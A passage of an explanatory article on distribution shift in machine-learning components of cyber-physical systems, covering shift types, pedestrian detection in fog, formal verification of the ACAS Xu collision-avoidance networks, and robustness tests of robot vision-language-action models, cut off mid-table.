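# Distribution shift in cyber-physical systems: machine learning after deployment and the limits of ordinary software analysis

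## Learned components and how their environment changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. This difference can make a model that did well in testing perform badly in use, even if its code has no faults. The consequences are most direct in cyber-physical systems, where a wrong output moves physical equipment.

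The glossary entry *cyber physical systems* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a system that integrates computation with physical processes, so that its behaviour depends on both. Cars, aircraft, robots and power grids fit the description. The US National Science Foundation's *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)* gives the "tight, bidirectional interdependence" of computation and its surroundings as a defining feature. Software changes the physical world, and its next input comes from the world it has changed.

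Programmers write much of the software in these systems as explicit rules. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from data, through an algorithm that fits a mathematical function to examples. For example, a car may use a camera behind its windscreen to detect pedestrians so that it can brake for them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In the car, the camera does the sensing, and a neural network does the understanding by detecting from the pixels that a person is standing at a certain spot. Other software decides whether to brake, and the brakes act. Only the network is learned. The designers also state an operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is approved to run (engineers often call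 it the operational design domain, or ODD). For the camera, it might be paved city streets at up to 60 km/h.

### Training, testing and average error

To train the detector, people draw and label boxes around the pedestrians in a large set of images. An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical parameters (there may be millions or billions of them) to reduce a loss function, a score that rises with every missed object, wrong label and misplaced box. Training rarely brings the loss to zero. Even a loss of zero would not guarantee correct detections in new images, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

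What counts on the road is generalisation, correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. Engineers estimate it by holding some labelled images back from training and counting the errors on them. The number they want is an expected error, an average over all the situations the camera might meet, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p(x, y)

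Here x is an image, y is the right answer for it, f is the trained network, and ℓ is the penalty for the network's output (in the simplest case, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise). The distribution p(x, y) gives how often each pair of image and answer occurs. Nobody has a list of all the images, so the average has to be estimated from the test set. If the detector is wrong on 200 of 10,000 test images, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.3%.

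That margin holds only if the test images are independent draws from the distribution that the camera meets in use. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) states the usual assumption that the process generating the data stays constant through training, testing and deployment. Hodge and colleagues call this the "closed-world assumption" and write that developers often rely on it. If the engineers took all 10,000 images in California in summer, they can infer very little about the model's performance in a Scottish winter. Another 100,000 Californian images would narrow the margin without making it any more relevant. Statistical guarantees on a model's error exist, but the National Academies committee points out that their assumptions do not hold in practice.

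The committee also compares error rates. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, researchers regard 5% error as excellent, while safety standards for critical subsystems call for failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because a camera takes many images of the same pedestrian and one miss need not cause a collision, but the gap is wide even before any distribution shift occurs.

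### Which part of the distribution changes

One can split the joint distribution in two ways. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models students' learning, gives the notation:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y) is how often each answer is correct. The probability of each answer given the input is p(y | x), and p(x | y) is how often each input occurs given the answer. Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors change and which stay the same.

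In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The camera receives more dark images, but a person in the dark is still a person. *CaDrift* (2026) makes the same point about cars, whose definition does not depend on the weather. Hodge and colleagues list ordinary physical causes: a camera that produces blurred images, a camera mounting that degrades and vibrates, more fog than the designers planned for, and a car built for American roads being imported into Britain.

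Errors can rise even when the right answers stay the same, for two reasons. First, training fits the network closely only where it had plenty of images, so the network does worse on inputs that the training data barely covered. More training data can fix this. Second, darkness and fog remove information from the image, so even the best possible detector would err more often. Dealing with this requires adding another sensor or driving more slowly.

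Tests on production cars suggest how much performance can depend on conditions. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring association AAA drove four recent models at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road. At night the cars avoided it in 60% of runs, compared with none in AAA's 2019 tests of earlier models. By day, with the dummy in high-visibility clothing, they avoided it in 95% of runs, according to AAA's fact sheet (2025).

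*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2025) reports tests of three cars in which the pedestrian dummy's clothing and the street lighting were varied. A Honda and a Mazda did not slow at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, under any of the lighting conditions. A Subaru stopped in time in every run but one. When the dummy wore white, the Honda did not slow on an unlit road, but it cut its speed by 95% under weak lighting and by 62% under stronger lighting. Because these tests measure whole cars, including the brakes, they cannot establish whether a learned component caused the failures, and IIHS says it is not clear why two of the three systems failed to respond to the dummy with reflective strips.

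In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a tram stop opens on a street where the camera already operates, and the share of images that contain a pedestrian rises from 2% to 20%, but pedestrians look the same as before. An ambiguous image might show a dim upright shape that is ten times as likely to appear in an image with a pedestrian as in one without. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the image contains a pedestrian rises from 17% to 71% after the stop opens. A detector that still assumes the old 2% rate will dismiss too many such shapes.

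In concept drift, p(y | x) changes, so the right answer for the same input changes too. The strict definition also requires p(x) to stay fixed. Concept drift could affect a pedestrian camera if the manufacturer decided that a person on an electric scooter now counts as a pedestrian, but a change in weather does not cause it. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives a more physical example. A network that controls traffic signals receives the number of vehicles in each lane. When travel patterns change, the same count can lead to very different traffic at the junction over the next few minutes, and the signal timing that used to suit that count may no longer suit it.

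A change in p(x) shows up in the images themselves. Engineers typically need freshly labelled data to detect a change in p(y | x), as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes, and someone has to supply those labels while the system is running. Terminology varies, and researchers who work on data streams often call every change in the distribution concept drift and refer to covariate shift as "virtual" drift. A single event can also involve more than one kind of change. When a hospital robot that used to deal with staff starts dealing with patients, it receives different inputs, and some of its old responses to them are wrong.

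### How fast it changes

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes a drift by its start, its end and the width between them. A sudden change has a width of zero. For example, after a garage replaces a car's windscreen, every camera image has a slightly different tint from the next journey onwards.

Slower change comes in two forms. In gradual change, old and new conditions coexist for a while as the new ones become more common, as when a city replaces its orange street lamps one district at a time. In incremental change, a single condition moves through intermediate states, as when a lens hazes over. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses these terms and gives the slow effect of a changing climate on crops as an example of incremental change. Some researchers treat both forms as one kind.

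Recurring change brings back conditions the system has met before. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as an example, and *The Window Dilemma* gives the weekly swing in public transport use between working days and weekends. The pace of change affects what engineers can do. They can date a sudden change and compare the system before and after it, which they can't do when a lens slowly hazes over. When change recurs, a team that retrains its model only on the latest few months of data may discard winter images it will need again in December.

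### Where the mismatch comes from

The National Academies committee traces distribution shift to three causes. One is thin coverage of the operating domain, where the system enters conditions that its approval includes but its training data barely covers. The committee's examples are stop signs photographed in harsh conditions and a robot gripper whose success rate dropped drastically when the scene or the gripper's shape changed. Hodge and colleagues make the same distinction with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operating domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned that sign from the few images available. Approval to drive on a road therefore does not show that the model has learned to handle it. Coverage is also hard to measure with images, because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by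 pixel, and many teams train on data collected for another purpose.

Simulated training data can also cause distribution shift. Staging hundreds of near-collisions with real children would be too dangerous, so developers generate these scenes by computer. The simulated streets differ from real ones in ways the network may have learned.

The remaining cause is a change in how often rare cases occur. Training tends to lower the overall error by accepting worse performance on rare cases to do better on common ones, so the error rate rises when the rare cases become common. The committee's example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

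The committee separately discusses open worlds, which are environments that nobody has fully mapped or modelled. A system in an open world will encounter new things even within its operating domain, such as a kind of vehicle that did not exist when the engineers collected their data, or a person riding one. Better coverage of known conditions does not solve this problem. Someone has to notice the new thing, which is itself hard, then gather and label images of it, retrain the detector and perhaps change how the car behaves near it. The committee considers this cycle a requirement for any system in an open world.

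### The arithmetic of fog

A change in the mix of weather can raise a model's average error even if the model and its error in each kind of weather stay the same. Suppose the pedestrian detector errs on 1% of images in clear weather and 20% in fog. If 5% of its images are foggy, the average error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. If 30% are foggy, it is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7%.

The same arithmetic shows why training can leave a detector badly placed for such a change. Compare a second detector that is slightly better in clear weather and worse in fog:

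| | Error in clear weather | Error in fog | Average with 5% fog | Average with 30% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 1% | 20% | 1.95% | 6.7% |
| Second detector | 0.8% | 23% | 1.91% | 7.46% |

A team that chooses by average error on data with 5% fog will pick the second detector, which is the worse of the two in a foggier place. The average also doesn't reflect the risk to a pedestrian crossing in fog, because the second detector errs one time in five in those conditions, however rare fog is.

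The figures are invented, but measurements show the same pattern. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that models detected fewer objects in fog than in clear weather and fewer still in rain, and that detection was least stable at night. It is harder to put a firm number on the fog column. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the usual detector scores average over many confidence thresholds, while a car uses one chosen threshold, so the scores do not directly give the share of pedestrians it would miss. Real test images of bad weather are also scarce. Foggy Driving, one of the public sets, has 101 images, so if each counted as one trial, an observed error of 20% would be compatible with a true error from about 12% to 28%.

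### When actions change the next input

The weather changed the inputs in the fog example, but a cyber-physical system also changes its inputs through its own actions. If the detector reports a pedestrian half a second late, the car brakes late, and the next image shows the person closer, perhaps at an angle that was rare in training. A program that sorts holiday photographs has no such feedback loop, because mislabelling one picture does not change the next.

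Robotics researchers have studied the effect in imitation learning, where a controller learns from recordings of an expert. The recordings cover the situations that experts get into. A small mistake carries the learner slightly outside them, where it has less data and is likely to make a larger mistake. In a simple model of lane-keeping, each step multiplies the car's distance from the lane centre by a factor a and adds 1 cm of steering error. Starting from the lane centre, a car with a = 0.9 keeps correcting itself and never strays more than 10 cm, while a car with a = 1.1 is more than 11 metres off after 50 steps.

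How fast such errors can grow depends on the kind of action. For discrete choices, such as moves in chess, Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the gap between training error and error in use grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved that the gap can be much larger for continuous actions, such as steering angles. They constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in use exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's data. The physical systems in these problems are stable, so disturbances die out on their own. But the learner does not know the dynamics, and the recordings are consistent with two different systems. Any controller that imitates the expert well enough for both will destabilise one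 of them. In a simulation of such a problem, a controller that did nothing ended up with smaller errors than every learned controller.

This worst-case result proves that such problems exist, but not how many real robots face one. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to limit the errors when the system is stable, such as having the controller commit to several actions at a time. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can also limit the errors.

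Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, warn that errors in cyber-physical systems can compound with drastic physical consequences, but add that distribution shift does not always lead to failure. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the cart moved very differently than in training, but the pole stayed safely upright. Changes in mass did little harm on average, while stronger gravity and a certain range of pole lengths did more. Feedback lets errors grow but also gives a controller repeated chances to correct them, and which effect is stronger depends on the system.

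### Examples in place of a specification

Engineers check ordinary code against a written specification. The specification for the car's brake controller might require it to apply full braking within 200 milliseconds when the detector reports a pedestrian within 30 metres. A reviewer can compare the code with that requirement, and a tester can time the response. Some properties can be proved mathematically, but the proof covers only what the specification states.

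Nobody knows how to write an equivalent specification for the pedestrian detector, because it would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Instead, the National Academies committee writes, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples." No such set includes every possible image. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that for an image between two training examples, the network should give an answer between theirs. Engineers also cannot find the gaps by inspecting a large network's parameters, according to the committee, so a team has to test its detector in fog to learn how it performs there.

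## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: what a proof covers

Engineers have several ways to check ordinary safety-critical software against its specification. Suppose a program must warn a pilot if another aircraft is within 2 km and getting closer, or if air traffic control has sent an alert. Engineers trace this requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check it, so that no requirement goes unimplemented and no code is there without a reason. Other engineers then review the code.

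To find out how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, engineers measure structural coverage. The simplest measure is the share of statements that ran at least once during testing. A stricter one, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself while the other conditions stay the same. The aviation software standard DO-178C asks for it in the most critical code. The warning rule has three conditions and therefore eight combinations of yes and no, but four tests are enough:

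| Test | Within 2 km | Getting closer | Controller's alert | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the distance, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the aircraft is getting closer, and tests 3 and 4 only in the alert. The two tests in each pair have different outcomes. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" between the first two conditions, tests 2 and 3 would both produce a warning and reveal the mistake.

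Static analysis tools examine code without running it and look for errors such as division by zero. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a component, which can be a learned one, satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) treats verification and testing as separate activities, and developers return to their data or training if a component fails either one.

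Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reviewed the 34 techniques that the 2011 edition of the car industry's functional safety standard lists for individual software units, and found that about 40% do not apply to learned components. One such technique is to avoid using the same variable name for several purposes, but a trained model has nothing that corresponds to a variable name. Some techniques still work, such as testing values at the edges of the allowed range or deliberately damaging the network's weights to see what happens. Others, such as walking through the code with colleagues, would need adapting. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adds that the usual methods remain suitable for the software that trains and runs a model, but are poor at catching errors caused by missing training data or a changed environment.

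### The ACAS Xu networks

Aircraft collision avoidance is researchers' standard example of what proof can do for a learned component. Large commercial aircraft already carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and advises them how to avoid it. For its planned successor, ACAS X, designers model encounters between aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty and compute the best action for each situation. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, stores the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes these networks as an early prototype.

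Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the own aircraft, and the speeds of both. Which of the 45 networks is used depends on the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine possible values) and the previous advice (five possible values). Each network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

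Each network has 300 internal units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. As Katz and colleagues point out, that cannot rule out a bad answer somewhere between the tested points, because the inputs vary continuously. They wrote a program, Reluplex, that can. One of the properties they checked says that if an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the own aircraft, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". In numbers, the property covers every combination of inputs in which:

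- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away (457 to 549 m),
- it lies within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead,
- its heading is within about 2.4° of directly opposite, and
- the own aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more (about 299 and 293 m/s).

Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks the property applies to. The proofs took 28,156 seconds in total, a little under eight hours. Testing could not have proved the property, because the region contains infinitely many inputs.

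The region is also small and covers only the end of an encounter. At those speeds, the aircraft approach each other at more than 590 metres per second, so they have less than a second left. Even if the own aircraft turned hard immediately, it would move only about 7 metres sideways in that time. The proof therefore shows that the network does not give absurd advice in this situation, but it does not show that following the advice would prevent a collision.

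### Why the code reveals so little

A few lines of code can run any of the 45 networks by multiplying, adding and applying ReLU at each layer. A reviewer could confirm in minutes that those lines are correct but would learn almost nothing about when the network advises a left turn, because that depends on the weights. Nearly every input runs the same arithmetic, unlike in the warning rule, where different situations run different parts of the code. The network code's only decision is whether a number is above zero, and the computer makes that decision 300 times in a single encounter, so one test will usually satisfy MC/DC for the whole program.

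A network with two units is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

A tester who tries x = 2 gets 2 − 1 = 1. Both units are active (their outputs are above zero), so this one test has run all the code and switched on the whole network. Now change the weights and leave the code alone:

g(x) = 3 ReLU(x) − 5 ReLU(x − 1)

At x = 2, this network gives 6 − 5 = 1, and both units are again active. But at x = 1 it gives 3, while f gives 1. If any output above 1 were dangerous, a safe network and a dangerous one would both have passed the test, with the same result and the same coverage.

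Researchers have tried to design coverage measures that suit networks better. One of these, neuron coverage, counts a unit as covered once some test raises its output above a threshold. They hoped that tests that activate more units would find more errors, as tests that reach more code tend to do in ordinary software. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by altering algorithms that search for inputs a network gets wrong so that they also tried to raise neuron coverage. The test sets with higher coverage revealed fewer errors. Their images were also less natural, and the network's answers to them favoured some classes over others.

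Later work has mostly supported this scepticism about counting neurons. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated another critical study with a larger model and sharper images. They confirmed that searches guided by coverage found errors less effectively than searches guided by the network's gradients (how its output responds to small changes in the input). In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) accepted that the existing measures were poor but defended the general idea. Their replacement measures how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. It correlated well with test-set diversity and helped to find errors.

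Coverage still has some use, because a unit that no test has activated is a sign that something remains untested. But a high coverage score is weak evidence of safety, and even a perfect measure of test diversity would not provide the correct answers needed to check the network's outputs.

### From bounds to a proof

To prove something about every input, a verifier calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For f, the input lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x) also lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a minimum of 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 2 − 0 = 2, so the output must lie in [−1, 2].

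This result is correct but loose. The output could reach −1 only if x were 0 in the first unit and 2 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not track that both units receive the same x. If the specification required the output never to be negative, the verifier could not confirm that the network meets it, even though it does.

Splitting the problem into cases restores the lost information. The first unit never has a negative input here, so only the second can switch on or off:

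- If x is at most 1, the second unit gives 0, and f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is at least 1, the second unit gives x − 1, and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range is therefore [0, 1], which completes the proof. Within each case, the network is a linear formula, which computers handle easily.

Checking every case is difficult because each unit that can be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so n such units can require up to 2ⁿ. For the 300 units of one ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A better method may avoid most of them, but probably not for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every network and property unless P = NP.

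Reluplex looks for a counterexample, an input in the stated region for which the network breaks the property. It writes the weighted sums as linear equations, starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU relationships, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases, on and off, only after having to repair it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which shows that many units are always on or always off in the region. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others. If every remaining case leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds. The head-on property needed 52,080 splits across the 42 networks, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum.

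Reluplex did not prove some other properties. One was that a network should never advise a strong turn when there is plenty of vertical separation. This property covers nearly the whole input range, and Reluplex ran out of time. Another was that, with plenty of vertical separation and a weak left turn as the previous advice, the network should either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an encounter in which the network did neither and its answer also differed from the table. The error had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

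In a third case, the problem was an unnecessary property. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

### Why the example is favourable

ACAS Xu has two advantages over a camera system. It has few inputs, each with a physical meaning, so an engineer can describe a head-on encounter with a range for each of five numbers. It also has a table of intended answers, so when the network disagrees with the table, someone can check the intended answer and decide whether the difference matters.

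The pedestrian detector has neither advantage, since no formula defines which pixels make a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues discuss the possibility that this gap is permanent. Pedestrians are a human category, and there is evidence that people cannot define such categories completely with rules but also need examples. Partial rules are still possible. For example, if a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, software can discard detections of taller ones. That rule removes some false alarms, but it doesn't help detect pedestrians the network misses.

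Burton shows how much even a short requirement leaves open. For "Detect a pedestrian in the road", engineers must also specify what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the detector must find one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many images in a row the detector may get wrong before the car does something unsafe. They can settle all of these with numbers except what counts as a pedestrian.

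Verification researchers usually get around this with local robustness. They take an image that a person has labelled and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same whenever each pixel changes by no more than a small amount, often called ε. A computer can check this property precisely, and it is useful against an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image. But the proof covers only images within ε of the labelled one, and the National Academies committee notes that real changes, such as different weather, often do not fit such simple descriptions. Fog, for example, changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, in a pattern that depends on how far away things are.

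### The state of verification in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. The set includes the query on which Reluplex had run out of time.

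The overall winner, a program called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition. Its results on some of the sets show how performance varies with the task:

| What the queries concern | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Not settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Object detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
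| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifiers trained to be easier to certify | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects, with slight camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Large image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a real advance. In 2025, the National Academies committee still listed networks of this size among the open challenges, and described verification as orders of magnitude behind current perception models. A large number of parameters alone no longer prevents a proof. The size of the input region and the number of units that can switch within it also matter, and the regions in these queries are often tiny. In the indoor set, for example, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, which a vibrating camera mount on a car could easily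 exceed.

The object detector is the closest match in the competition to the pedestrian camera. Its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, and the property requires only that at least one box still identifies the same object when the pixels change slightly. Each of the 66 proofs therefore covers only small pixel changes to a particular image and doesn't show that the detector recognises objects in general.

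The tools did worst on the traffic-sign queries. None of them proved any, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. These networks also show why local robustness is different from robustness to distribution shift. One network trained on German signs scored 96% on German signs, but 88% on Belgian signs and 82% on Chinese ones, even after the testers removed every sign type missing from the German set. A proof about small pixel changes around a German sign would not have predicted the two lower scores.

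Training a network so that its robustness is easier to prove makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. One network in the competition, a classifier of small photographs, is correct on 84% of its test images, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% that the answer is correct and stays the same when pixels change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures are 57% and 35%. An engineer designing a safety function would have to ask whether the guarantee justifies so many more errors on ordinary inputs.

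### Errors in the verifiers

Relying on a proof means relying on the program that produced it. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct results. In the competition, Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the thirteen tools. One tool had 955, largely because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Another had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one.

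A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. In a set of 200 queries about small vision transformers (a common type of image model), one tool reported proofs for all 200, while the overall winner reported 123. The set's designers had already removed most cases with a known counterexample, and they warn that the set may not reveal faulty verifiers. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would reduce the amount of software that has to be trusted.

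Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. It was among the five tools with no incorrect answers. Coding agents may soon make verifiers easy to build, which is another reason to check verifiers' results independently.

### Proofs about the whole loop

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single output of the network, but in flight, each turn the aircraft makes changes the network's next input. A closed-loop proof covers the whole sequence of outputs and turns by including a mathematical model of how the system moves.

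Bak and Tran did this for ACAS Xu in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed favourable conditions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and manoeuvres ideally, and an intruder that flies straight. They still found encounters that end in a collision. This is consistent with the Reluplex proofs, because a network can satisfy every property on a list and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns. It shows that the proven properties did not amount to a specification of collision avoidance.

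The 2026 competition includes several closed-loop problems. One set concerns safety certificates for nine control tasks. Each certificate is a function that marks out a set of safe states, and the proof must show, across the whole state space, that the controller keeps the system inside that set once it is there. Three tools settled all 12 queries, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Another set concerns a neural network that stabilises a simulated quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions. The two best tools settled all 80 queries, proving 68.

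These systems are small, with between two and six state variables and no cameras. For the quadrotor proofs, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them, because verifiers handle ReLU units more easily than sines and cosines. The tools therefore proved only that the controller stabilises the approximation. Whether it stabilises a real drone depends on how closely the approximation matches that drone, and the match could get worse if the drone carried a heavier battery or flew with a chipped propeller.

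### Can a proof cover the weather?

A defender of formal verification can reply that proofs can cover more than tiny pixel changes. If engineers can model a change in the environment, they can include the model in the proof. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, and the National Academies committee calls the approach promising.

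Researchers first train a generative model, a network that takes an ordinary image and a few control numbers and produces an altered version of the image. For fog, the control numbers might represent its density and colour. They then join this model to the classifier to form one larger network. Finally, they choose an image and a range for the control numbers, and use a verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every altered image the model can produce from that range. This matches real conditions much better than a limit on each pixel, because a small change in the control numbers can alter the whole image in a realistic way.

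The method also works, at least on small problems. The competition has 72 queries based on this research, and six tools settled all of them, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The images in these queries are handwritten digits slanted sideways (a shear), and the competition produced no proofs about images of pedestrians in fog.

Larger networks and faster verifiers may close part of that gap. A problem that is harder to fix is that the generative model is itself learned. It produces the kinds of fog in its training data, and the proof covers only the images it can produce. If real fog at dusk scatters headlights in a way the model never learned, the proof does not cover those images. Engineers could not detect this with the verifier. They would have to compare the generated images with real ones from the places where the car will drive, and that comparison relies on sampling and testing,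 with all the limits described in the previous section.

Each proof also starts from one labelled image. To support a claim about pedestrians in general, engineers would need proofs for many images and a statistical argument that those images represent the pedestrians the car will encounter.

The reply therefore succeeds in part. Modelling fog turns the vague demand that a detector cope with it into a statement that a computer can prove or refute, and a counterexample gives developers a specific image to work on. But the uncertainty about real fog has only moved from the classifier to the generative model, which may not represent fog accurately.

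### Which parts of a proof can expire

Burton writes the safety requirement for a learned component as a contract, which applies to every proof in this section:

for every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

Here M(i) is the component's output, A is the set of assumptions about the input and the surroundings, and G is the guarantee. In the head-on property, A is the list of ranges for distance, direction, heading and speed, and G is the requirement that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Burton does not expect anyone to prove such a contract for all inputs to a realistic perception system, and proposes collecting evidence that the guarantee holds with a high enough probability.

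Where a proof exists, it stays valid as long as the weights do not change. If the developers retrain the network, they need a new proof. For ACAS Xu, running the whole set of queries would now take six hours even if every query used its full time limit.

The proof's assumptions may stop holding after deployment. Burton notes that a safety argument must also show that they remain valid during operation, and the proof itself cannot show this. Suppose a distance sensor drifts until it reads 10% too high. An intruder at 1,700 feet then appears to be at 1,870 feet, outside the range of the head-on property. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to that encounter.

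The advice in the ACAS Xu table also depends on a model of how aircraft behave when they meet, and that behavior can change. If many intruders began to carry systems that turn them away automatically, the best advice for the same five numbers could change, which would be concept drift. Every proof about the networks would still hold, but some of the properties they establish might no longer describe safe advice.

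## Robots in simulated unfamiliar conditions: what testing can show

Developers of camera-guided robots rely on testing because formal proofs cover too little of what a camera might see in a kitchen. Much of this testing happens in simulation, where failures break nothing and a computer can run thousands of trials.

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output the movements of a robot arm. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks in four suites of ten. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. The best models succeed in more than 95% of attempts, but the test conditions closely resemble the demonstrations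 the models learned from.

### Ten models and seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on LIBERO tasks under changed conditions. They varied seven things:

- the camera that views the whole table (for example, moving it up to twice as far away or turning it by 2 to 10 degrees)
- the arm's starting pose
- the wording of the instruction
- the lighting
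- the textures of the table and the room
- the image quality, by adding blur or fog
- the layout, by adding objects or moving the target

They generated 500 variants for each combination of suite and change, 14,000 in all. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, first under the original conditions and then under each change.

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image quality | Layout |
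|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
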